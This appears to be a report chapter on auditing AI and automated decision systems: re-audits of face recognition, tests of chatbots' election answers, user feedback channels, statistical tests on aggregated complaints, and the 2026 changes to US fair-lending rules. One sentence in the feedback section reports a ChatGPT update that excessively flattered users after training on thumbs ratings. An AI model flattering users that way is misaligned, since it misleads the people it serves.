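All three named companies improved a great deal in little more than a year, so the original error rates did not reflect a limit of the technology. Amazon's product still made nearly as many errors as the worst products in the first audit, so the whole industry had not improved at the same pace. Together, these results are decent evidence that the audit made a difference.

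The re-audit is weaker evidence about the effect of public pressure. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in the first round, so they may also have improved, from an even worse start. The researchers did not randomly choose which companies to name. They also sent the companies their results before publication, so private notice may have caused some of the improvement that people credit to bad publicity. And because the re-audit used the same photos, a company could have improved its score by concentrating on similar pictures, without doing as well on everyday photos.

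Some objections to face recognition remain even when it makes fewer errors. Yee and colleagues note that it is a routine tool for watching communities of colour in the United States. People who object to that surveillance have little reason to welcome software that recognises them more reliably.

### Testing what chatbots tell voters

Outside auditors now test chatbots too. Roughly a quarter of American adults use a chatbot every day, according to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). Shortly before the US midterm elections, McQue's NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) described a test of seven products. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using questions that real voters ask.

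In October 2026, 13.9% of the AI chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), summarising an NPR story, adds that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

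Error rates varied widely around this average. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, those of Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and those of OpenAI's ChatGPT one time in ten. If the testers put the same number of questions to each product, the other four must have averaged about 7%. These figures measure accuracy, not whether some groups of voters got worse answers than others.

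Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, which lets other companies' software send questions directly to the model. Some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there, so the results may not have reflected the chatbot most people use. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on Claude's website.

If the website test was thorough, that reply largely answers the objection. The developer interface is still worth testing, because a voter may use the model through another company's app. In that case the app's maker is the deployer and may have to add its own safeguards. An audit should report results for the website and the developer interface separately, since different companies may have to fix the problems found in each.

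Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Outsiders can check this claim by asking the same questions again, much as Raji and Buolamwini did with the face photos. They would have to update the correct answers as deadlines pass.

A chatbot's score also depends on what the test measures. States United Democracy Center's *Research Finds AI Connects Voters With Authoritative Election Information Less Than 50%* reports that, in a test, ChatGPT and Google AI sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. A chatbot could give the right deadline and still fail this test, leaving the voter with no easy way to check the answer.

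### Tools that help users audit

Researchers have built tools to help people without technical training run better tests. One of them, IndieLabel, helps users audit software that classifies text, such as filters for abusive comments. A user rates a small number of comments, and the tool predicts how that person would rate thousands more. It then shows where the software's ratings differ from those predictions, so one person can look for patterns across a large collection. The predictions may be wrong, so users still have to read the comments behind any pattern they find.

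WeAudit is for software that generates images from written descriptions. Before designing it, Deng, Wang and colleagues (*WeAudit*, 2025) interviewed seven practitioners who had already involved users in testing their companies' AI products. The practitioners wanted each report to explain what the user saw, why it might be harmful and to whom. They also wanted a way to check reports without discarding minority views, and some background on the person reporting, because someone from the affected group may understand the harm better.

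Users provide these things on the tool's report form and describe what the output would look like if the company fixed the problem. Practitioners may not plan to adopt the user's solution, but the description often makes the complaint clearer. To protect their privacy, users can tick a box saying that a report concerns their own identity, without giving further details.

Deng and colleagues had 45 university students use WeAudit to test Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The students wrote 164 reports, and 74% of them compared the results of different descriptions. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until he put them next to those of "Indian people" and noticed that the Pakistani pictures were of much worse quality. This kind of fault is hard to see in a product that shows one result at a time.

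Ten practitioners, three of whom had taken part in the earlier interviews, then reviewed the tool and the reports and found them useful. Some asked for a rating of how severe each harm was. Dozens of reports were hard to interpret, perhaps because the form had no question about who would use the picture and for what. The study had no comparison group without the tool, so it cannot show how much WeAudit improved the students' work. It also did not track whether any report led to a change in a product.

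### Whose complaints get attention

Everyday audits favour faults that are easy to show and share, and people who already have an audience. In nine of the 15 cases that Shen and colleagues collected, a researcher or technology worker started the audit. Shen's team found the cases partly by searching the news and social media, so the list leaves out complaints that nobody noticed.

Two cases show that the publicity a complaint gets can have little to do with whether it is proven. Small business owners suspected the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums, attracted wide press coverage and filed nearly 700 lawsuits, but they never proved the claim and the lawsuits failed. Guests on Booking.com could easily show that giving a hotel the lowest mark on every question produced a score of 2.5 out of 10. They could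 talk to one another on the site only through their reviews, and few people heard about the problem. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1, so a complaint can succeed without much publicity.

Twitter's cropping software had also drawn a complaint in January 2019, when it cut the heads off two women in a news site's picture but kept the heads of the two men. Hardly anyone else tested it at the time. Twitter later checked 100 photos of women and 100 of men. About 3% of the crops in each group missed the head, usually because the software had picked out something else, such as the number on a sports shirt. These results, which nobody had in 2019, did not support the suspicion that the model focused on women's bodies. Yee and colleagues add that a picture cropped to a woman's chest can demean her whatever the software was responding to.

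In the WeAudit study, race and gender still made up 69% of the tags that students used for affected groups, even though the tool pointed out neglected topics. Several practitioners said they would use other users' surprise to decide which reports to handle first, and one explained that surprise predicted how people would react if someone posted the case on Twitter. Deng and colleagues warn that ranking reports this way helps the company avoid bad publicity more than it helps the people harmed.

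Asking other people to confirm a report can also lead to a valid report being dismissed. Deng and colleagues paid 84 online workers to check the students' reports. In a few cases, most of the workers could not see why a result was harmful, although every member of the research team could. The team suspects these reports came from students whose group had few members among the workers. A company that ranked its reports by votes would rank those cases low.

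## Feedback channels and how complaints become evidence

A company that waits for complaints to go viral will miss most of them. To find the rest, it needs a feedback channel, a regular way for people to report a problem to someone who can look into it. Channels differ in who can use them and what they record, and both limit what anyone can later prove from the reports.

| Channel | Who can report | What it records | Who must answer | What gets lost |
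|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Any user of the feature | A vote, usually tied to one output | Usually nobody | The reason for the vote |
| Report form in the product | Any user who finds it | A category and perhaps a comment | Usually nobody | Problems that fit no category |
| Customer complaint | Customers | The customer's account of the case | The company, sometimes by a legal deadline | The pattern across cases |
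| Flaw disclosure or bounty | People who can document a flaw | The flaw, often with steps to reproduce it | The company, if it has promised to | How many people the flaw affects |
| Regulator's complaint database | Customers of the firms it covers | The complaint and the firm's reply | The firm | Complaints from people who don't know it exists |
| Public incident database | Anyone, though most entries come from the news | An event involving some AI system | Nobody | Failures that never make the news |

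### Thumbs and report forms

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies collect feedback on AI that writes text or makes pictures. The researchers worked with the online marketplace eBay. They inspected 40 products, most of them widely used, and found that 8 had no feedback mechanism. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, rated the mechanisms in a selection of products. Finally, the researchers gave 13 eBay users a prototype and an imaginary problem, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and watched how each user reported it.

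Users who got an unhelpful answer went straight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. When the problem was more serious, some users took the buttons for a simple vote and searched the menus for a way to report it, while others wanted to tell the chatbot itself. A product that offers only these buttons therefore probably undercounts its worst failures. Users also disagreed about whether a thumbs-down referred to that one answer or to the whole feature, so if the count rises, the company may not be able to tell which of the two has become worse.

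Many products follow the vote with a list of possible problems. These lists always covered answer quality, such as accuracy or tone, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content, and users sometimes had to open a second menu to find those options. Even eBay's staff found some of the wording hard to understand, and wondered what it meant for a model to be "lazy".

Bias was particularly hard to present as a category on the form. Some users could not see how "Stereotyping or bias" would apply to a shopping site, and those who chose it also ticked "Offensive or inappropriate". Frik and colleagues therefore recommend a merged option, "Offensive or biased". This makes the form easier to use but weakens the evidence about fairness. If a shopping assistant steered women towards equipment for lower-paid work or more expensive loans, few people would call the result offensive. The company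 would also have to read the comments to separate such reports from complaints about swearing.

Most products did not explain who would read the feedback, whether the company would train a model on it, or what other data would go with it. Some showed a privacy notice only after they had sent the user's vote. Only two of the 13 users guessed that the company might attach information they had not typed in, such as their location or purchase history.

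Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons but adding a separate "Report a problem" option for serious cases. After a vote, the form should list six to eight common problems, let people choose more than one, and leave room for a comment. They advise companies to keep the options about bias and harm even if hardly anyone uses them. This is good advice because a rare report of discrimination may matter more than many complaints about tone.

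The study is better evidence about confusing design than about how people behave when something has really gone wrong, because the users' problems were imaginary. The users were all eBay customers aged 36 to 70. eBay funded two of the four authors, employs the other two, and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information. The two authors from outside eBay ran the user tests and analysed the results.

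Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can also do harm if a company trains a model on them without examining what they mean. OpenAI withdrew a 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and named a training signal based partly on these ratings as one cause.

### Complaints, flaw reports and incident collections

A complaint to customer service gives a much fuller account than a thumbs-down, and the customer usually gets a reply. But staff tend to handle complaints one at a time and consider each one finished once they have answered it. Five employees can each settle a complaint about the same credit rule without knowing about the other four complaints.

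Flaw disclosure lets outsiders report a fault in a product to the company responsible, with or without a bounty. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that such schemes mostly aim to fix the particular fault in each report. They add that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, often takes place before release and uses a selected group of people.

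One good flaw report can be enough evidence of a problem when other people can repeat the test. For example, anyone can type the same request into a chatbot and see whether it gives the same insulting answer. But a refused loan applicant cannot apply again as a person of the opposite sex with an identical history, so flaw reports are much less useful for credit decisions.

Public incident databases cover AI systems of every kind. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that collects news stories automatically. Dai and colleagues mention an entry about police in New Orleans using banned facial recognition software. The entry is a useful record of what the police did, but it doesn't include how often the software identifies the wrong person. The number of entries in such a database largely reflects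 news coverage.

### A regulator's complaint database

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which penalised Apple and Goldman Sachs over card disputes, forwards consumers' complaints to the companies concerned. A company has 15 days to reply, or 60 if it first sends an interim explanation. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 352,400 in 2019. Companies replied on time to 99.6% of the complaints the CFPB sent them.

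Companies often respond to a complaint without changing anything. They closed 53% of the complaints with an explanation alone and 37% with some relief other than money, such as correcting a credit record. Fewer than 1% of all complaints led to a payment, though 12% of credit card complaints did.

The volume of complaints has become a problem. About 88% concerned credit reports and similar records, and the CFPB blames AI tools for helping people flood the system with duplicate and spurious claims. Companies sent back about 469,800 complaints because they suspected fraud, and one credit bureau sent back more than 90% of these. The CFPB leaves such complaints out of its public database. Many may well be fraudulent, but this policy means a company's suspicion can keep a complaint about that company out of public view.

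For over a decade, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published people's own accounts of their problems if they agreed. It stopped on 14 August 2026, according to Orrick's *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations* (2026). The CFPB argued that the accounts were unverified, told only one side and needlessly harmed companies' reputations. It still collects complaints and shares them with other agencies, and it moved the published accounts to its public records page.

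In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, Jacobs (2026) described repeatedly relying on the complaints as a reporter at the news organisation ProPublica. In *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, Pluta (2026), a former director of the office that handles the complaints, also opposed the change.

Nobody can work out a company's error rate from these accounts, as the Bureau says, but that is a weak reason to stop publishing them. A reporter or researcher can treat a one-sided account as a lead and check it. The New York inquiry into the Apple Card began with one such unverified account.

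### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues think that reports become much more useful when somebody combines them and has to act on the result, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People report their experiences of one particular system, such as a bank's model for deciding on loans. Everyone affected by the system can take part, which for the loan model means everyone who applied. An administrator collects the reports, combines them over time to judge how the system behaves, and must act on certain results.

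In one example, a nonprofit organisation collects reports about a bank's loan model. Applicants give their demographic details and explain why they suspect discrimination. If the reports together suggest discrimination against one group, such as Black applicants in good financial health, the nonprofit starts gathering evidence for a possible legal case, even if no single report proves discrimination.

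Who runs a feedback channel affects what can be done with the reports. A company that collects reports on its own system knows when it changed the model and can repair it, but it can also ignore an awkward result or keep it secret. A hospital that uses AI to draft doctors' notes can warn its staff about common errors and press the supplier to fix them. An outside group can go to the newspapers or to court, but it sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money.

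US health agencies work this way with vaccines. They collect reports of side effects and look for any that occur unusually often after a particular vaccine. Dai and colleagues know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for an AI system, but they describe two narrower projects. FairFare gathered data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, and its statistics influenced legislation. The nonprofit Mozilla used a browser extension to collect examples of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its recommendations as a result.

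These projects make the idea plausible, but each was designed to measure something specific. A permanent, open channel would be easier to abuse, because people could organise a campaign of false reports, as they do with bad reviews. The people worst affected might also never hear that the channel exists.

### Whether US complaints led to wider enforcement

Dai and colleagues contrast the vaccine system with the CFPB's complaint database. To their knowledge, insights from the database have not led to further enforcement or legislation. They attribute this to the Bureau's focus on getting each complaint answered.

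The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Consumer Response Annual Report* objects to fraudulent complaints partly because they make it harder to assess risk at companies and decide where to act. Its *Consumer Response Intake Form*, a filing about the form that complainants fill in, gives supervision and enforcement as reasons for sharing complaint data. The CFPB's performance report for the 2025 financial year says it reviewed complaints for evidence of "debanking", the unjustified refusal or closure of bank accounts.

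The clearest link is between complaints and rule-making. The CFPB's *Four million complaints more than just a milestone* notes that more than half of the published complaints concerned credit reporting, then mentions that the Bureau had begun work on new rules in that area, including one to remove medical debt from credit reports.

Dai and colleagues' claim therefore seems too strong. The Bureau does look at complaints in combination and says they influence where it directs enforcement. However, none of these statements includes an example of an enforcement case that began with a pattern in the complaints, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the data made. The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Complaint Process Database* (2025) credits the Bureau with winning more than $20 billion in relief for consumers, some of it directly related to complaints, but does not specify how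 much.

The Bureau has no published rule about which pattern of complaints will make it act, so a change of leadership can matter far more than a change in the complaints. Americans for Financial Reform's *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026) counts 47 enforcement cases the Bureau had dismissed or terminated under its current leadership, and only one it had begun. The group campaigns for stricter regulation and is hardly neutral, but complaints were reaching record levels over the same period.

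### From a share of reports to a risk of harm

Combining reports also raises a statistical problem, because the administrator knows who reported but not how many people the system harmed. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows what an administrator can learn by comparing two proportions.

Let s be a group's share of all reports, and p its share of the population that could have reported, such as everyone who applied for a loan. The test checks whether the group is over-represented among the reports by more than a chosen factor, β. The null hypothesis is s < βp, and the alternative is s > βp. For example, if a group makes up 20% of applicants and β is 1.5, rejecting the null hypothesis means there is convincing evidence that the group files more than 30% of the reports.

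Over-representation does not yet prove greater harm, because some groups may simply report more readily. To allow for this, take the number of reports a group files and divide it by the number of harms it suffers. This ratio includes mistaken reports from people who suffered no harm. A group's reporting rate is its rate of harm multiplied by its ratio of reports to harms, and the same is true of the whole population. By Bayes' rule, s / p equals the group's reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. Therefore:

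s / p = (group's harm rate / average harm rate) × (group's reports per harm / average reports per harm)

The first bracket is the group's relative risk, which the administrator wants to know. Suppose the group files at most b times as many reports per harm as the average, so the second bracket is at most b. If the test shows that s / p is at least β, the relative risk must be at least β / b.

With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

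A hypothetical lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 2,000 are over 60. It wrongly refuses 500 people, including 140 of those over 60. The harm rate is 7% for older applicants and 5% overall, so the true relative risk is 1.4. The administrator receives 200 reports, 70 of them from older applicants. Older applicants file 35% of the reports and make up 20% of applicants, so s / p = 1.75. They file 70 / 140 = 0.5 reports per harm, against an average of 200 / 500 = 0.4, so b = 1.25.

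The administrator can see only the 200 reports and the applicants' ages. The conclusion depends on both the 1.75, which comes from data, and the 1.25, which is an assumption about how people behave.

Dai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on a group's absolute harm rate, meaning the share of its members who are harmed. Let t be the rate at which harmed members of the group report, and f the rate at which unharmed members report, both divided by the average reporting rate for the whole population. If t is greater than f, the group's harm rate is at least (β − f) / (t − f). For β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, this gives (1.5 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 0.5, so the system harms at least half the group. Again, the reports alone are not enough to determine t or f.

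### Testing while reports arrive

An administrator will want to check reports as they come in, because waiting a year could leave thousands more people with unfair decisions. But ordinary statistical tests assume that the analyst decides beforehand how much data to collect, so running one after every new report makes a false alarm more likely.

The betting-style test that Dai and colleagues use avoids this. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from a particular group. The odds are fair if the group's true share of reports is βp. If the share is βp or lower, the gambler can't expect to make money, however long the game lasts, and the chance of ever turning the $1 into $10 is at most one in ten. Large winnings are therefore good evidence that the group's share is higher than βp.

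The test keeps the logarithm of the fortune as a running score, ω (omega), which starts at 0. After each report it updates the score:

new ω = old ω + ln(1 + λ(x − βp))

Here x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ (lambda) is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. A report from the group raises the score, and any other report lowers it.

The test also adjusts the bet as it learns. It calculates z = (x − βp) / (1 + λ(x − βp)) and then sets:

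new λ = old λ + 2.22 × z / (1 + the sum of every z² so far)

The test sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The bet grows when the group keeps appearing among the reports and shrinks when it does not, and the adjustments get smaller as reports accumulate. The 2.22 is a rounded constant from earlier work on this way of adjusting bets.

For a group with p = 20% and β = 1.2, βp is 0.24. With λ = 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's fortune by 1 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 1.38, and any other report multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.88. If 24% of reports come from the group, gains and losses balance on average. If 35% do, the fortune tends to grow.

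The administrator usually does not know in advance which group to worry about, so the test runs a separate game for each one. More games mean more chances of a lucky streak, so the fortune needed to trigger an alarm rises with the number of groups. To keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 10% with 115 groups, the gambler must turn $1 into 115 / 0.1 = $1,150, which is a score of about 7.05. In the example above, with 35% of reports coming from the group and the bet fixed at 0.5, reaching that score would take roughly 240 reports.

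Dai and colleagues tried the test on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2, the test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, the last of which arrived on 23 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. But the researchers knew which side effect to look for, while an administrator in early 2021 would first have had to suspect it.

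### The mortgage experiment

No public scheme collects loan applicants' reports in this way, so Dai and colleagues simulated one. They used US mortgage applications from 2019, a year for which The Markup had found large racial gaps in approvals between applicants with similar finances. They took about 183,000 refused applicants at three of the largest lenders and divided applicants into 115 groups by combinations of race, sex and age.

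An applicant counted as harmed if the lender refused them despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning their debts were manageable for their income. The data sort applicants into four levels on this measure, from healthy to struggling. The researchers simulated three patterns of reporting. In the first, the probability that a refused applicant reported the refusal fell from 90% for the healthy to 10% for the struggling. In the second, every refused applicant reported. In the third, the probability rose from 10% for the healthy to 90% for the struggling, so most reports came from people who did not count as harmed.

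Each version was run 100 times with the reports in random order. The table shows the average number of reports before the betting-style test first raised an alarm, with the average true relative risk of the group it identified in brackets.

| β | Healthier applicants report more | All refused applicants report | Healthier applicants report less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
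| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The 16,425 figure comes with a qualification, because one of the 100 runs had not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports.

The groups that the test identified suffered more harm than average, even when most reports came from people who did not count as harmed. Raising β made the test much slower, and the groups it found were only slightly worse off. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low β and raising it later, and they show that doing this on the same data is statistically valid.

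A large lender's applicants could file this many reports. If one in 100 refused applicants had reported, regardless of their finances, the administrator would have had about 1,830 reports from the year. That is more than the average the test needed at β = 1.4, but not more than the average it needed at β = 1.6.

The researchers compared the betting-style test with two versions of a simpler one, which counts a group's reports and raises an alarm when the count is far enough above the expected number. The stricter version guarantees the same limit on false alarms as the betting-style test, but it was much slower. At β = 1.2, with healthier applicants reporting more, it needed 2,002 reports to raise an alarm, while the betting-style test needed 638. (A sentence in the paper reverses the order of these two tests, but the paper's results are clear.) At β = 1.8, with the same reporting pattern,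 the stricter version raised no alarm within 40,000 reports.

The looser version needed only 85 reports in the first of those cases, but its limit on false alarms is approximate, especially with few reports. In one setting, with β = 1.6 and healthier applicants reporting less, the groups it identified had an average relative risk of only 1.05. The neighbouring values of β gave 1.47 and 1.58, so the 1.05 may be a mistake or a quirk of the data. Even so, a company would want stronger evidence than 85 reports before concluding that its model discriminates.

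The experiment's measure of harm also has a weakness that matters more than the choice of test. It is the number of healthy applicants refused in a group, divided by the total number of applicants in that group. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of healthy applicants from every group. If 60% of one group is healthy, compared with 40% of all applicants, then 6% of that group counts as harmed, compared with 4% of all applicants. The group's relative risk is 1.5, although the lender treated healthy applicants from every group alike. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is far from enough to show discrimination.

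### When groups differ in willingness to report

The method depends on b, which is hardest to estimate when a complaint has just been widely publicized. After David Heinemeier Hansson's tweets, women with low Apple Card limits had a new reason to suspect discrimination and to say so. If the New York regulator had run this test on complaints from that week, it could easily have found women over-represented even if Goldman had treated both sexes alike.

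The imaginary lender shows how large this error can be. Suppose it harms 100 older applicants, or 5% of them, the same rate as for everyone else. Suppose also that they file 70 reports, or 0.7 per harm, compared with the average of 0.4. They still account for 35% of the 200 reports, so the administrator sees the same data as before and, still assuming that b is 1.25, concludes that their risk is at least 1.4 times the average. But the second bracket is actually 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, so their risk relative to the average is 1.75 / 1.75 = 1, which means it equals the average.

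Under-reporting can hide real harm. If a lender harms a group twice as often as average, but the group files only half as many reports per harm, its share of the reports will equal its share of applicants. A test that compares those shares will probably miss the problem. People may report less often if they expect banks to refuse them, distrust the authorities or have trouble with the language of the form. An administrator should therefore never treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a system is fair.

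The mortgage experiment did not really examine this danger. In the simulation, an applicant's willingness to report depended only on their finances, so a Black woman of 30 and a white man of 60 with the same debt level were equally likely to report. That may be far from true in real life. The test succeeded under all three reporting patterns, which is encouraging but does not show that it can work when some groups distrust the channel.

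The test also tends to identify larger groups before smaller ones that are harmed equally, because larger groups' reports accumulate faster. Dividing people into finer groups can reveal a problem that averages hide, but each group then contributes fewer reports.

To address b, an administrator can survey a random sample of applicants, including those who never reported, and ask what happened to them and whether they complained. The administrator can also check a sample of the reports against the lender's files to see how many describe real harm. The lender can go further and compare outcomes in its full records, using the reports mainly to decide where to look.

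## What discrimination law requires of live lending and hiring systems

If a lender finds a gap in outcomes between groups in its own records, the law may require it to act. Until 21 July 2026, US federal credit rules treated an unjustified gap as possible discrimination even if the lender had not intended it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now reads federal credit law as forbidding only intentional discrimination. Federal housing and employment laws and some state laws still cover unintended effects, so a gap that is lawful in car loans may be unlawful in mortgages.

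### The effects test in credit

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, mainly to stop lenders discriminating against women. It later added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance, among other grounds. The Act covers loans to businesses as well as to individuals. Regulation B contains the detailed rules for applying it.

From 1977, Regulation B included the effects test, which came from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court heard a case against a power company that required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black people than white people, and the company could not show that they were related to doing the work well. The Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate.

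Regulation B applied the same reasoning to lending, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. A lender could defend a practice that harmed a protected group more than others only if the practice met a legitimate business need and a less harmful one could not reasonably have met that need equally well. Applicants did not have to prove that the lender intended to discriminate.

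### What the 2026 rule changed

The CFPB's new rule, published on 22 April 2026, removed the effects test from Regulation B and added a statement that the test does not apply under the Act. Lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral factor as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

The hypothetical lender that rejects people with recent breaks in employment would still violate federal credit law if its managers chose the rule because they wanted fewer female borrowers. On the Bureau's reading, the lender would not violate that law if they honestly believed the breaks predicted default, no matter how many women the rule excluded or how poorly it predicted default.

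The Bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. The old rule covered "acts or practices", while the new one covers only statements in words or images. A lender's decision about where to advertise is no longer enough to break the rule. The rule therefore probably no longer covers most software that chooses who sees a loan advert, unless someone set it up to exclude a group. NCLC expects lenders to use this freedom to show their best products to some groups and their worst to others.

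A third change limits what a lender can do about a gap it finds. Special purpose credit programmes let lenders offer credit to people whom their normal standards would exclude. For-profit lenders may no longer restrict these programmes by race, colour, national origin or sex. A bank that discovered it was approving few women could therefore no longer set up such a programme for them, and would have to look for the cause in its ordinary lending rules.

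The duties to send adverse action notices and keep records did not change. An applicant can therefore still ask why the lender refused her, even where federal credit law no longer helps her challenge the rule behind the refusal.

### The legal argument and the lawsuits

The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics. The Bureau concluded that these words do not refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG (2026). According to the law firm Winthrop, the Bureau also relied on the fact that the Supreme Court has never held that every anti-discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims. The Bureau acknowledged that people had relied on the old reading but thought it more important to follow the statute.

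NCLC replies that the Supreme Court used the same phrase approvingly in *Griggs*, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind. When Congress extended the Act in the 1970s, committees in both chambers wrote that they intended the effects test to apply to credit. Congress has since amended the Act several times without removing the test. Eight federal agencies and departments endorsed it in 1994, and later administrations of both parties kept it.

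The wording of other laws makes the dispute closer than NCLC suggests. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, partly because its text refers to the consequences of actions. That Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home on a protected ground, and the main employment law forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no similar phrase, which is the best argument for the Bureau's reading. The strongest evidence against that reading comes from the committee reports, which the present Supreme Court usually gives little weight.

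Courts do not have to accept the Bureau's view. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges have had to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. This weakens the authority of the new rule and any argument that rests on 50 years of the old one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

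The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, DC, in May 2026 to have the rule canceled. It argues that the rule conflicts with the Act and that the Bureau's acting director lacked the authority to issue it. It also objects to the rulemaking process, including what it considers a poor cost analysis and a comment period of only 32 days. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders have been able to rely on it since July.

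On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second lawsuit, this time in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes it as a challenge to all three changes. NCLC is one of the two organisations representing the plaintiffs, so its analysis of the rule comes from one side of the dispute.

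### Where unintended effects still count

| Product or decision | Federal law on unintended effects | State law |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, car loans, personal and student loans | Not covered, in the Bureau's view; courts may disagree | Covered in some states |
| Mortgages and other home loans | Covered by the Fair Housing Act | Covered in some states |
| Hiring, by race, sex or disability | Covered | Covered in some states |
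| Hiring, by age | Covered for employees; courts disagree about applicants | Covered in some states |

The Fair Housing Act applies to loans for buying or improving a home and to other loans secured by one. In January 2026 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its own regulation on disparate impact. Borrowers could still bring disparate impact claims under the Act itself, because repeal would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing them. But they would lose the detailed federal rules for such cases and could expect less help from the department.

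For credit cards and other loans unrelated to housing, state law matters most. Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, but not all of these laws cover unintended effects. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's Department of Financial Services, which investigated the Apple Card, has reminded lenders in writing that a decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state.

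A national lender usually runs one model for all its states. If it tests that model on its New York applicants and finds an unjustified gap, the same gap probably exists elsewhere. It could keep the old model for states with weaker laws, but then it would have to maintain two models and explain publicly why it treats women better in New York. For most national lenders, the federal change is therefore a poor reason to stop testing.

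### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts had already used its own consumer protection law against a lender over its models. On 10 July 2025 the state's Attorney General, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a settlement with the student loan company Earnest (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change how it lends. It denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

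The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes how the lender Earnest screened applicants in stages before calculating a risk score used to recommend whether to approve a loan and at what interest rate. The early stages included "knockout" rules, which rejected anyone who failed a fixed condition. Until June 2023, one of these rules rejected every applicant who had neither US citizenship nor a green card before they could submit a full application, so nobody considered whether they could repay.

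Until September 2017, the score for people refinancing student loans took into account the average default rate at the applicant's college. A reliable borrower could therefore get a worse score because other people from the same college had not repaid their loans. The Attorney General alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

Employees could also override the model. A senior credit officer or a committee was supposed to approve any exception, but until 2018 underwriters, the staff who assess applications, changed decisions and interest rates at their own discretion. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written guidance on how to weigh them. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a discount the model would not have given. Earnest did not routinely record these decisions, and applicants with similar finances sometimes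 got different results.

According to the Attorney General, Earnest's staff were a source of the bias that its software then spread, although companies often present human review as a safeguard against biased software. Earnest designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. It never tested its models for disparate impact. Its policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending policy, but the compliance officer never received any.

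### From the settlement to product requirements

A product team has to turn the company's duties under the settlement into conditions that someone can check. The last column below gives examples, which are not in the settlement.

| Part of the process | Duty on Earnest | Possible requirement |
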